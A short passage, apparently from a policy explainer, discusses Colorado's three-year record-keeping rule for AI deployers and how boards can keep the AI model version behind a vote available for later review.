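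Colorado requires deployers to keep, for at least three years after a decision, the records needed to show that they complied with the law. These may include version identifiers and changelogs, which would help identify the system that voted. They would not show whether a committee member had decided before reading the system's recommendation, but the rebuttable presumption gives companies a reason to record that too.

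Three years may also be too short. A loan approved in January 2027 could fail in 2031, and the developer may have withdrawn the model by then. A board that wants to rerun the AI's vote later should either get a written commitment from the developer to keep that version available, or run the alternatives it cares about at the time of the vote and file the results with the minutes.
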